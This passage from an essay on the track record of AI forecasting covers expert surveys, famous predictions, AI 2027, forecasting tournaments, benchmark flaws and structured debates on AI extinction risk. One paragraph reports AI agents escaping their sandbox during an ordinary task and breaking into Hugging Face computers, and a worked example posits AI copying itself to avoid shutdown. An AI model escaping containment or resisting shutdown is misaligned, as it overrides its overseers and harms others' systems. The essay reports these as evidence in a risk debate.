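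The evidence on the two newer software tasks is less formal. Coding agents that build working websites from a written specification went on general sale in 2025, so that year is a reasonable guess for when AI could first build the payment site. PostTrainBench, a test released in late 2025, gives an AI agent a small open language model and a few hours to improve the model's score on a set benchmark. Several agents did this without help, which is close to the survey task of improving a model's performance on a benchmark chosen beforehand.

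Folding laundry has taken longer than researchers expected. The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes in 2024, but the survey's milestone requires the quality and speed of the median clothing store employee. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to reach that milestone about 28 years before winning the Putnam math competition.

### How accurate the 2016 forecasts were

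*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) is the fullest scoring of the forecasts for the 32 tasks. Levermore used the median answers of respondents who had named years to estimate how likely they had thought each task was to be achieved by February 2023, then judged whether anyone had publicly achieved it with AI. He estimated that they expected about nine tasks to be achieved by then. He counted ten, but thought the true number could be from seven to fifteen.

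By that measure, the experts predicted the overall pace of progress well. Levermore also found that their Brier score of 0.21 would have worsened to 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Another edition of the same post gives the experts' score as 0.19.

The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore instead shuffled the experts' forecasts among the tasks at random, and the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest. But shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, which greatly worsens the Brier score, so it's an easy test to beat.

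AI had achieved four of the eight tasks that the experts had thought at least 50% likely by then, and six of the other 24. This suggests some forecasting skill, though with only eight tasks it could be luck. AI progressed faster than the experts expected in language and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The four likely tasks it hadn't achieved were folding laundry and three kinds of computer game. The six less likely tasks it had achieved included writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Large language models account for most of these six surprises, so they are closer to one forecasting error than to six separate ones.

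Alexander judged the same forecasts "just right". By his count, six tasks came earlier than the median date and six came later or were overdue. He was most impressed by the forecast for the school essay, which the experts had dated to 2023, the year he judged that AI could write one. But the date that Grace and her co-authors published in 2017 was 2026. The 2023 date comes from using only the answers of people who named a year, and the same choice makes the forecast for Python code less accurate.

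### Why the later surveys look worse

Respondents in the summer of 2022 had six more years of evidence, but their forecasts were poor. Alexander counts nine tasks that AI had done by early 2023, all before the new median dates. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT did five of them about three months after the survey closed, when the median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to do tasks barely correlated with the order in which it did them (0.1 to 0.2).

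Some of this contrast comes from the timing of the check. No median date from the 2022 survey had passed when Alexander wrote, so any task that AI had already done was necessarily early. The real evidence against the respondents is the number of early tasks. If each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance of being done that soon, AI should have done about three of them, but it had done nine.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks before the 2022 survey. It had beaten professional poker players in 2019, and had sorted unfamiliar images into classes and written simple Python code by 2021. AI Impacts kept these tasks in the survey so that its questions would match those of 2016. The median respondent in 2022 expected AI to succeed at poker in 2027 and at the other two tasks in 2025. Respondents had to say how many years remained, and some may have assumed that AI could not yet do any task on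 the list. But many evidently didn't know what had happened outside their own specialty.

Grace and colleagues also found that, of 18 tasks they compared across the surveys, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer rounds than in 2016 and only three had earlier ones. The 18 are probably the tasks charted in the 2017 paper. In Alexander's figures, exactly three of those moved earlier by 2022: proving theorems, the Putnam competition and writing a best-selling novel.

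A forecaster can move a date later without having made a mistake. If a task has the same 7% chance of being solved every year, the median wait is about ten years. A forecaster who assumed this in 2016 would say 2026. If the task was still unsolved in 2022, the same forecaster should say 2032, because the median wait would still be about ten years. The laundry forecast had to move in any case, because its first date had passed.

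That defence works only if the forecasters learned nothing else in the meantime, but AI researchers had watched language models improve throughout those six years. It also doesn't work for poker. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, such as about six years for something that seems hard but doable, whatever the year. He compares this to Platt's Law, a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Guesses of five to ten years were about right for many of the tasks in 2016 but too long for several of them in 2022, when those were only months away.

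The comparison is also mostly between different people, since only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. These respondents gave earlier dates for several near-term tasks than they had in 2016, but their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that change could be due to chance.

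ChatGPT, by contrast, seems to have shifted opinion toward earlier dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because a year had also passed, the average task was now predicted to be about two years closer.

### What "feasible" means

AI Impacts asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that a leading, well-funded laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it wanted to. This definition sensibly spares forecasters from guessing what companies will find worth doing. But it makes the forecasts harder to check, because although a company getting AI to do a task shows that it was feasible, the lack of an example may mean either that the task was impossible or that nobody tried.

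Judges can show that a forecast was too late much more easily than that it was too early, because a task may remain undone only because no company tried it. The video game Angry Birds is the best example. The 2016 experts were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by about 2022, and Alexander counts this as the one forecast that fell outside their 90% range. But the experts were right if a leading company could have done it with a year's work, and such a company has little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Levermore allowed for this definition by giving each forecast an extra year, so a task expected in early 2022 counted as on time if someone had done it by early 2023. He also thought he had probably undercounted the tasks that had been done, since companies may do things they don't announce.

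The tasks are also vague. For example, a phone banking system must not annoy customers more than a human does, and an essay must earn "high grades". Alexander has AI passing the essay task in 2023, but Levermore listed it as not yet done in February 2023. In a comment on the LessWrong version of Levermore's post, a reader graded an essay by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and found it short of a high mark. Levermore replied that GPT-4, which came out a month after his cut-off, probably met the standard, though he hadn't checked in depth. Alexander's own verdicts also differ between his tables. His table for 2016 counts transcribing accented speech and making video from a new angle as done, while his table for 2022 counts both as not done.

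There were only about ten successes, so changing two or three verdicts would make the experts look slightly optimistic instead of slightly pessimistic.

### Individual hits and misses

Geoffrey Hinton made one of the best-known failed forecasts about AI. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

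Hinton's defence is partly fair, because software did become very good at finding particular abnormalities in scans. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, combine findings with the patient's history and answer for the result, and progress in image recognition doesn't by itself enable software to do those things. Hinton knew more about the technology than almost anyone, but he didn't know enough about radiologists' work. His advice on training them was a forecast about AI's effects on society, and his expertise helped him much less with that.

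Some more recent predictions of artificial general intelligence were also too early. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than the smartest human within about a year. Most researchers would not accept that either prediction came true on time, though today's systems do beat the best people at some intellectual tasks.

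Skeptics have made the opposite kind of error. In January 2022 Yann LeCun argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that text alone can't teach a machine about the physical world. His example was that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun can reply that they had learned to talk about tables without understanding them, and he may be right. But then his prediction wasn't about what chatbots could do, so no test could have shown it to be wrong.

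After ChatGPT got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm exam, he bet in January 2023 that no AI would get A grades on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later.

| Forecast | Made | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines can do any human work by 1985 | 1965 | They still can't | Too early by 41 years or more |
| Hinton: AI better than radiologists in five to ten years | 2016 | Good at finding some abnormalities, but not at the whole job | Too early |
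| Researchers: machines win the Putnam around 2050 | 2016 | 2025 | Too late by about 25 years |
| LeCun: text can't teach a model that objects move with a table | 2022 | Models answered correctly within about a year | "Never" was wrong, at least for the answers |
| Caplan: no A grades before 2029 | 2023 | 2023 | Too late by about six years |

The forecasts whose dates were too early were mostly about AI replacing people, while those whose dates were too late were mostly about AI passing tests. This would make sense if tests measure separate skills and jobs need all of them at once, along with reliability and someone to take responsibility. It also fits the gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations in AI Impacts' surveys. However, these are a few famous forecasts, remembered because they were wrong, so they can't show how often forecasts err in either direction.

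### AI 2027 and its grades

Forecasts that include intermediate steps are easier to check. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and three others, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The opening chapters contain predictions for 2025, some with numbers. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the middle of that year. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model scored 74.5%.

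The team graded its own 2025 predictions early in 2026. It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the story, and it found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. In the story, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until the spring of 2028.

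So the story was too fast, but not by decades, as Simon's prediction was. The grades deserve some caution, because the people who gave them had written the predictions. A more important limit is that 2025 was easier to predict than the later years. The dramatic events depend on AI research speeding up once AI systems do most of it, as Christiano argues it will. Forecasters could get 2025 nearly right by extending existing trends, whether or not they expected that speed-up.

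In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, given an ordinary task, left the environment meant to contain them and broke into computers at Hugging Face. For years many researchers had regarded warnings of such behaviour as speculation. The incident counts in favour of those who gave the warnings, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction. LeCun, who blames poor sandboxes, would say that the prediction was never about AI.

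### Forecasts for 2050

The 2016 survey is the best evidence that AI researchers as a group can judge the pace of progress, but it covers less than seven years. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over many. Respondents in December 2024 gave a 50% date of 2042 for HLMI, about 17 years away. If the 1.5-fold test did carry over to HLMI, dividing and multiplying those 17 years by 1.5 would give a range of 2036 to 2050, which is narrow by the standards of this subject. But the test compared only a few alternatives over a few years, and nearly everything that surprised the experts came from one invention. Another invention, or the lack of one, could make a longer forecast wrong by much more than a factor of 1.5.

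Experts' difficulty in predicting the order in which AI will master tasks matters more for forecasts about 2050 than it did for forecasts about 2023, because HLMI requires machines to master even the slowest task. In 2016, researchers expected mathematics to be among the slowest and laundry among the quickest, and they seem to have had that backwards. A forecaster who can't tell which task will be last can estimate the average pace correctly and still miss the date of HLMI by decades. The 2023 answers show the same difficulty. Respondents put HLMI at 2047 but the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, at 2050, even though mathematicians occasionally solve such problems and machines that outperform them at every task should be able to do so too.

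A 35-year forecast made in 2016 may already have proved too long, but nobody will know whether it was too short until after 2051. The Putnam result therefore does not show that long forecasts are usually too long. Simon's forecast has the opposite bias, since people noticed it because its date had passed. Past forecasts don't justify adding decades to today's dates or subtracting them. They are clearer evidence against confident claims, whether that machines will do everything by a particular year or that they will never do a particular thing.

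More forecasts can be checked soon. Half of the 2016 respondents estimated the chance that AI would be able to do each task within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. Respondents to the same survey expected AI to be able to drive trucks by 2027. The 2023 respondents expected robots to be able to wire a new house by 2040. If robots can do it by 2030, that will be some evidence that the group's dates for physical work were too late. If they still can't in 2045, HLMI by 2047 will look unlikely, though respondents gave that date only a 50% chance, so missing it wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

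## Forecasting tournaments: AI experts against trained forecasters

The researchers who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey judged the overall pace of AI progress fairly well. But nobody put the same questions to people chosen for their forecasting record, so we can't tell from the survey how much knowing about AI helped. A forecasting tournament allows that comparison because both groups answer the same questions and the organisers score their answers as the outcomes become known.

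### How the 2022 risk tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialized in AI; others worked in fields such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some of the 172 questions were about the next two or three years, and others were about dates as late as 2100.

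The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

Paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction doesn't work, because someone who says 0% gets paid if humanity survives, and nobody is left to score the forecast if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money therefore rewarded participants for persuading others, predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would say.

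In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Philip Tetlock and two co-authors recommend paying forecasters for predicting other people's answers, a method they call reciprocal scoring. Each participant gives her own probability and also predicts a group's median answer. If the median superforecaster says 1%, a prediction of 1.5% earns more than one of 6%. The hope is that a participant who expects the others to think carefully will do best by thinking carefully about the question herself. But if she expects them all to make the same mistake, her best strategy is to predict the answer they would reach by making it.

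The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best guessed others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the arguments better. But nearly half the participants were superforecasters, who gave low estimates, and people often assume that others agree with them. A participant with low estimates could therefore have guessed the superforecasters' answers well without knowing more about the risks.

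### How far apart the two groups were

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. In the rows about AI, the experts are the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
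| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowledge of neural networks can't explain that, but a general view of how fragile civilisation is might, as might a cautious temperament or membership of a community that worries about all these dangers. Figures from the full report, cited in readers' comments on the institute's announcement, make the last explanation plausible. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out,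 compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

Some skilled forecasters also disagree with the superforecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an outstanding record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe of any kind happened before advanced AI arrived. Only 13 of its forecasters answered the question, and people could survive a takeover, but those differences seem too small to explain the whole gap between its estimate and the superforecasters'.

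The two groups disagreed partly about timing. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave 9%. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that such AI, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070, their extinction estimate more than quadrupled, to at least 1.5%. That was about half the experts' estimate without that assumption. So the superforecasters expected slower progress, and they also seem to have expected less danger from advanced AI once it exists.

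The superforecasters' views on dates were not entirely consistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that AI would be transformative by 2070, meaning that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year. The institute also put superforecasters' predictions about hardware costs, spending and more efficient algorithms into a model by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting. The model estimates how much computing power it takes to train transformative AI and when somebody will be able to afford it. This gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters may have rejected Cotra's estimate of the computing power required, or doubted that such AI would speed up growth so much. They may also never have connected their separate forecasts.

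*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. In comments on the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written notes, and said that a dozen mostly anonymous usernames never felt like a team. Another wondered whether strong group identities had made both sides stubborn. Slow written exchanges between strangers are a weak test of whether people can persuade each other, so the result doesn't show that either side was unwilling to change its mind.

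### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on four tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
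| MATH, competition problems for school students | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but the climate questions make it less certain that technical knowledge was the reason, because there the experts missed by more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

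In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Two fields are too few to tell whether the AI experts saw something that outsiders missed, or whether people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it and AI happened to be the field where this made forecasts more accurate.

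The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations of participants' scores, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of that group at about the 3rd percentile.

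Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Similar rules outdid Tetlock's political experts. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

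### Scoring the olympiad forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 means certain and wrong. For an event that happens, a forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. The table shows each group's score on the olympiad question, treating the group as one forecaster.

| Forecast | Score, since AI reached gold level | Score if it had failed |
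|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups scored much worse than someone with no idea who answered 50% would have. If AI had fallen short, both groups would have scored very well, and far better than that person, so one question can't show which of these forecasters is better in general.

The Brier score also makes the two groups look closer than they were. The experts gave one outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour. If the four AI tests were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

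The four results were not independent, though. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised the scores on every test, so someone who underestimated that progress would have been wrong four times for the same reason. If the four results amount to a single piece of evidence, the experts' advantage is roughly 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one test. The true ratio is probably between 3 and 65 but nearer to 3, which is a real but modest advantage on AI benchmarks.

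### Why accuracy favoured neither view of extinction

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. They sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100. The more accurate groups were not consistently more worried or less worried. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

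The tournament found no sign that a better record on other questions carries over to forecasts of extinction. This weakens two common arguments: that the superforecasters' 0.38% is more credible because they have the better record, and that the experts' 3% is more credible because they came closer on AI benchmarks. Both figures are still worth quoting as the opinions of people who spent months on the question.

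However, skill and views on risk could still be related even if the measured correlation is near zero. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and a low estimate of risk were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores over 38 questions came from skill and the rest from luck. The expected correlation would then be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI.

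The full report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. When both sides predict the same events, no result can favour one over the other. This problem is harder to fix than the luck problem, which the organisers can fix by waiting for more questions to resolve. Here they would need questions on which the two sides disagree.

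The question of whether Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists is one of these, and it resolves in 2030. If he does, the result will favour the experts' 9% over the superforecasters' 1% by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1. The question is about how fast AI advances, so someone could answer it correctly and still misjudge how dangerous AI is.

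### The first checks on LEAP

The institute has since put new AI questions to its LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters, and a few already have partial answers. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best score any AI would get on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

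A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. When panelists answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. The new model solved five, a clear improvement on each earlier model but only two more than the four had solved together.

Luck can strongly affect scores on a set that small. If the problems were equally hard, a model that could solve 14% of them on average would still get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. If ten such models took the test, at least one would do so nearly four times in ten, and the question asks only for the best score. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, but the jump from 14 to 33% is weaker evidence of the true pace of progress than it seems.

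The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon also look low. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3.1 hours.

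The experts' median implied that the record would double about every seven months from the day the survey opened. It doubled in under three weeks, although a single new model can produce a jump that later ones don't repeat. The experts' figure will be too low if any model raises the record by another 18 minutes by December. A median forecast should turn out too low about half the time, so one such miss would be unremarkable, but a run of misses in the same direction, starting with the olympiad, is harder to explain by chance.

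### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

Tournament participants and LEAP panelists mostly expected too little from AI. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, surveyed people who expected a great deal. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom it reached through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior. About 73% had some experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome.

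| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
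| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on benchmarks. The no-change rule that did so well in the 2022 tournament would have failed badly here, since every score rose by a large amount. The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, where some respondents had assumed that the test would stay hard and others thought companies would hesitate to publish a score that made their models look dangerous.

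Part of the success on FrontierMath was luck. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median early answer was about 30% below the final result and the median late answer about 10% above it. These errors partly cancelled out, so the combined median of 40% was almost exactly right.

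Respondents did much worse on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The forecast would still have been too low with that figure, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated the growth in public attention, which they expected to rise about fivefold when it rose by about half.

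The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. All three ratings went up, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Respondents had underestimated how much models could help people with little training make CBRN weapons. But they were partly predicting a company's decisions, because OpenAI sets these ratings itself and dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could resolve.

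About a third of those who answered each question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, very close to the ideal 80%. For revenue only 58% did, so respondents were overconfident as well as inaccurate. The 81% is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because everyone answering a question shares the same result. The benchmarks therefore provide only five independent tests, not several hundred.

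As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy differed little between the camps. On the benchmarks, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored only very slightly better than people who expected it by then. The good benchmark forecasts therefore support later dates as much as 2030, the respondents' median date, although AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that they would naively suggest high-level machine intelligence is on track for 2030.

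The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also reports that among its own staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. These are strong results, but they include only staff who agreed to publish their names. Another participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had predicted somewhat too much progress on benchmarks and far too little revenue.

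### Whether benchmark scores measure progress

All these checks rely heavily on benchmarks, and a forecaster can predict a score correctly without knowing what it means. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, where people work on many things at once in millions of lines of code. Beating the human baseline on RE-Bench therefore doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job.

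The tests have also changed or turned out to be faulty. OSWorld's makers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after that month are hard to compare. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the near-perfect forecast of 40.7% predicted performance on a flawed test.

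SWE-bench Verified shows how a faulty benchmark can make a forecaster look wrong. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores stopped near 81%, but doubted that faulty problems were the cause. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had test cases that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved every other problem without cheating would therefore score about 84%. The respondents who forecast 88% may have been right about AI progress but overestimated the score that the test allowed.

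ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. LEAP's median superforecaster expects an AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert expects this by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of those who gave early dates also said that the victory would prove little. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and many questions are about weather, sport and financial data. New AI systems also get a chance to beat the score every two weeks, so one may eventually do so by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an obvious interest in this argument, but the objection about lucky winners also applies to LiveCodeBench Pro.

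Revenue avoids these problems because customers pay for what a system does for them, not for its test scores. The $30.4 billion is therefore the result hardest to reconcile with the view that benchmark gains are mostly empty. Revenue is also an imperfect measure, because companies may pay for tools that later disappoint them. But even respondents who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else predicted only about half of the $30.4 billion.

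## Structured discussions between experts who disagree

A tournament can show which group forecasts AI more accurately without explaining why the groups disagree. In the 2022 risk tournament, months of slow written discussion barely changed either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with video calls, more time and fewer people. It used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree describe each other's views as fairly as they can and look for evidence that would change their minds.

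### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the organisers chose two groups of 11 people. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, all of whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers picked people for their opposing views, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

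The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than the "extinction or disempowerment" in AI Impacts' surveys. It would not include machines taking control of a rich world with eight billion people in it.

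Before the discussions, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be unusually important. Most of them also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator present. Participants also argued on an online forum between calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

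| Group | Opening median | Closing median | Opening mean | Closing mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't move in any clear direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, though persuasion may not have been the main reason. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because politicians and the public were taking AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason related to the underlying argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

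The organisers considered four possible reasons for the disagreement: the two sides had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, or they saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before. At the end of the 2023 project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theory. Concerned participants gave nearly the same list when asked for the best skeptical arguments. For the concerned side, both groups listed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial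 pressure on developers to be careless.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, which seems right. Asking outsiders to guess which side had written each summary would have been a stricter test. Some participants also complained that the other group had misread their arguments. And people can repeat an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing.

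Still, ignorance is a poor explanation for this group's skepticism. They spent about two working weeks on the case for danger, could state it accurately, and ended with a median of 0.12%. This doesn't conflict with the link Field and Gates found between familiarity and concern, because the organisers had selected skeptics who reasoned well and then given them the literature.

### What a crux is worth

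If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their views closer together. Participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250. Participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of them and about an hour each on four. They gave the probability of each event, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened.

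A crux is valuable only if its answer is uncertain and would change a forecast. In an example from the report, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower it to 15.7%, because her two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. If they averaged anything else, she should change her estimate now.

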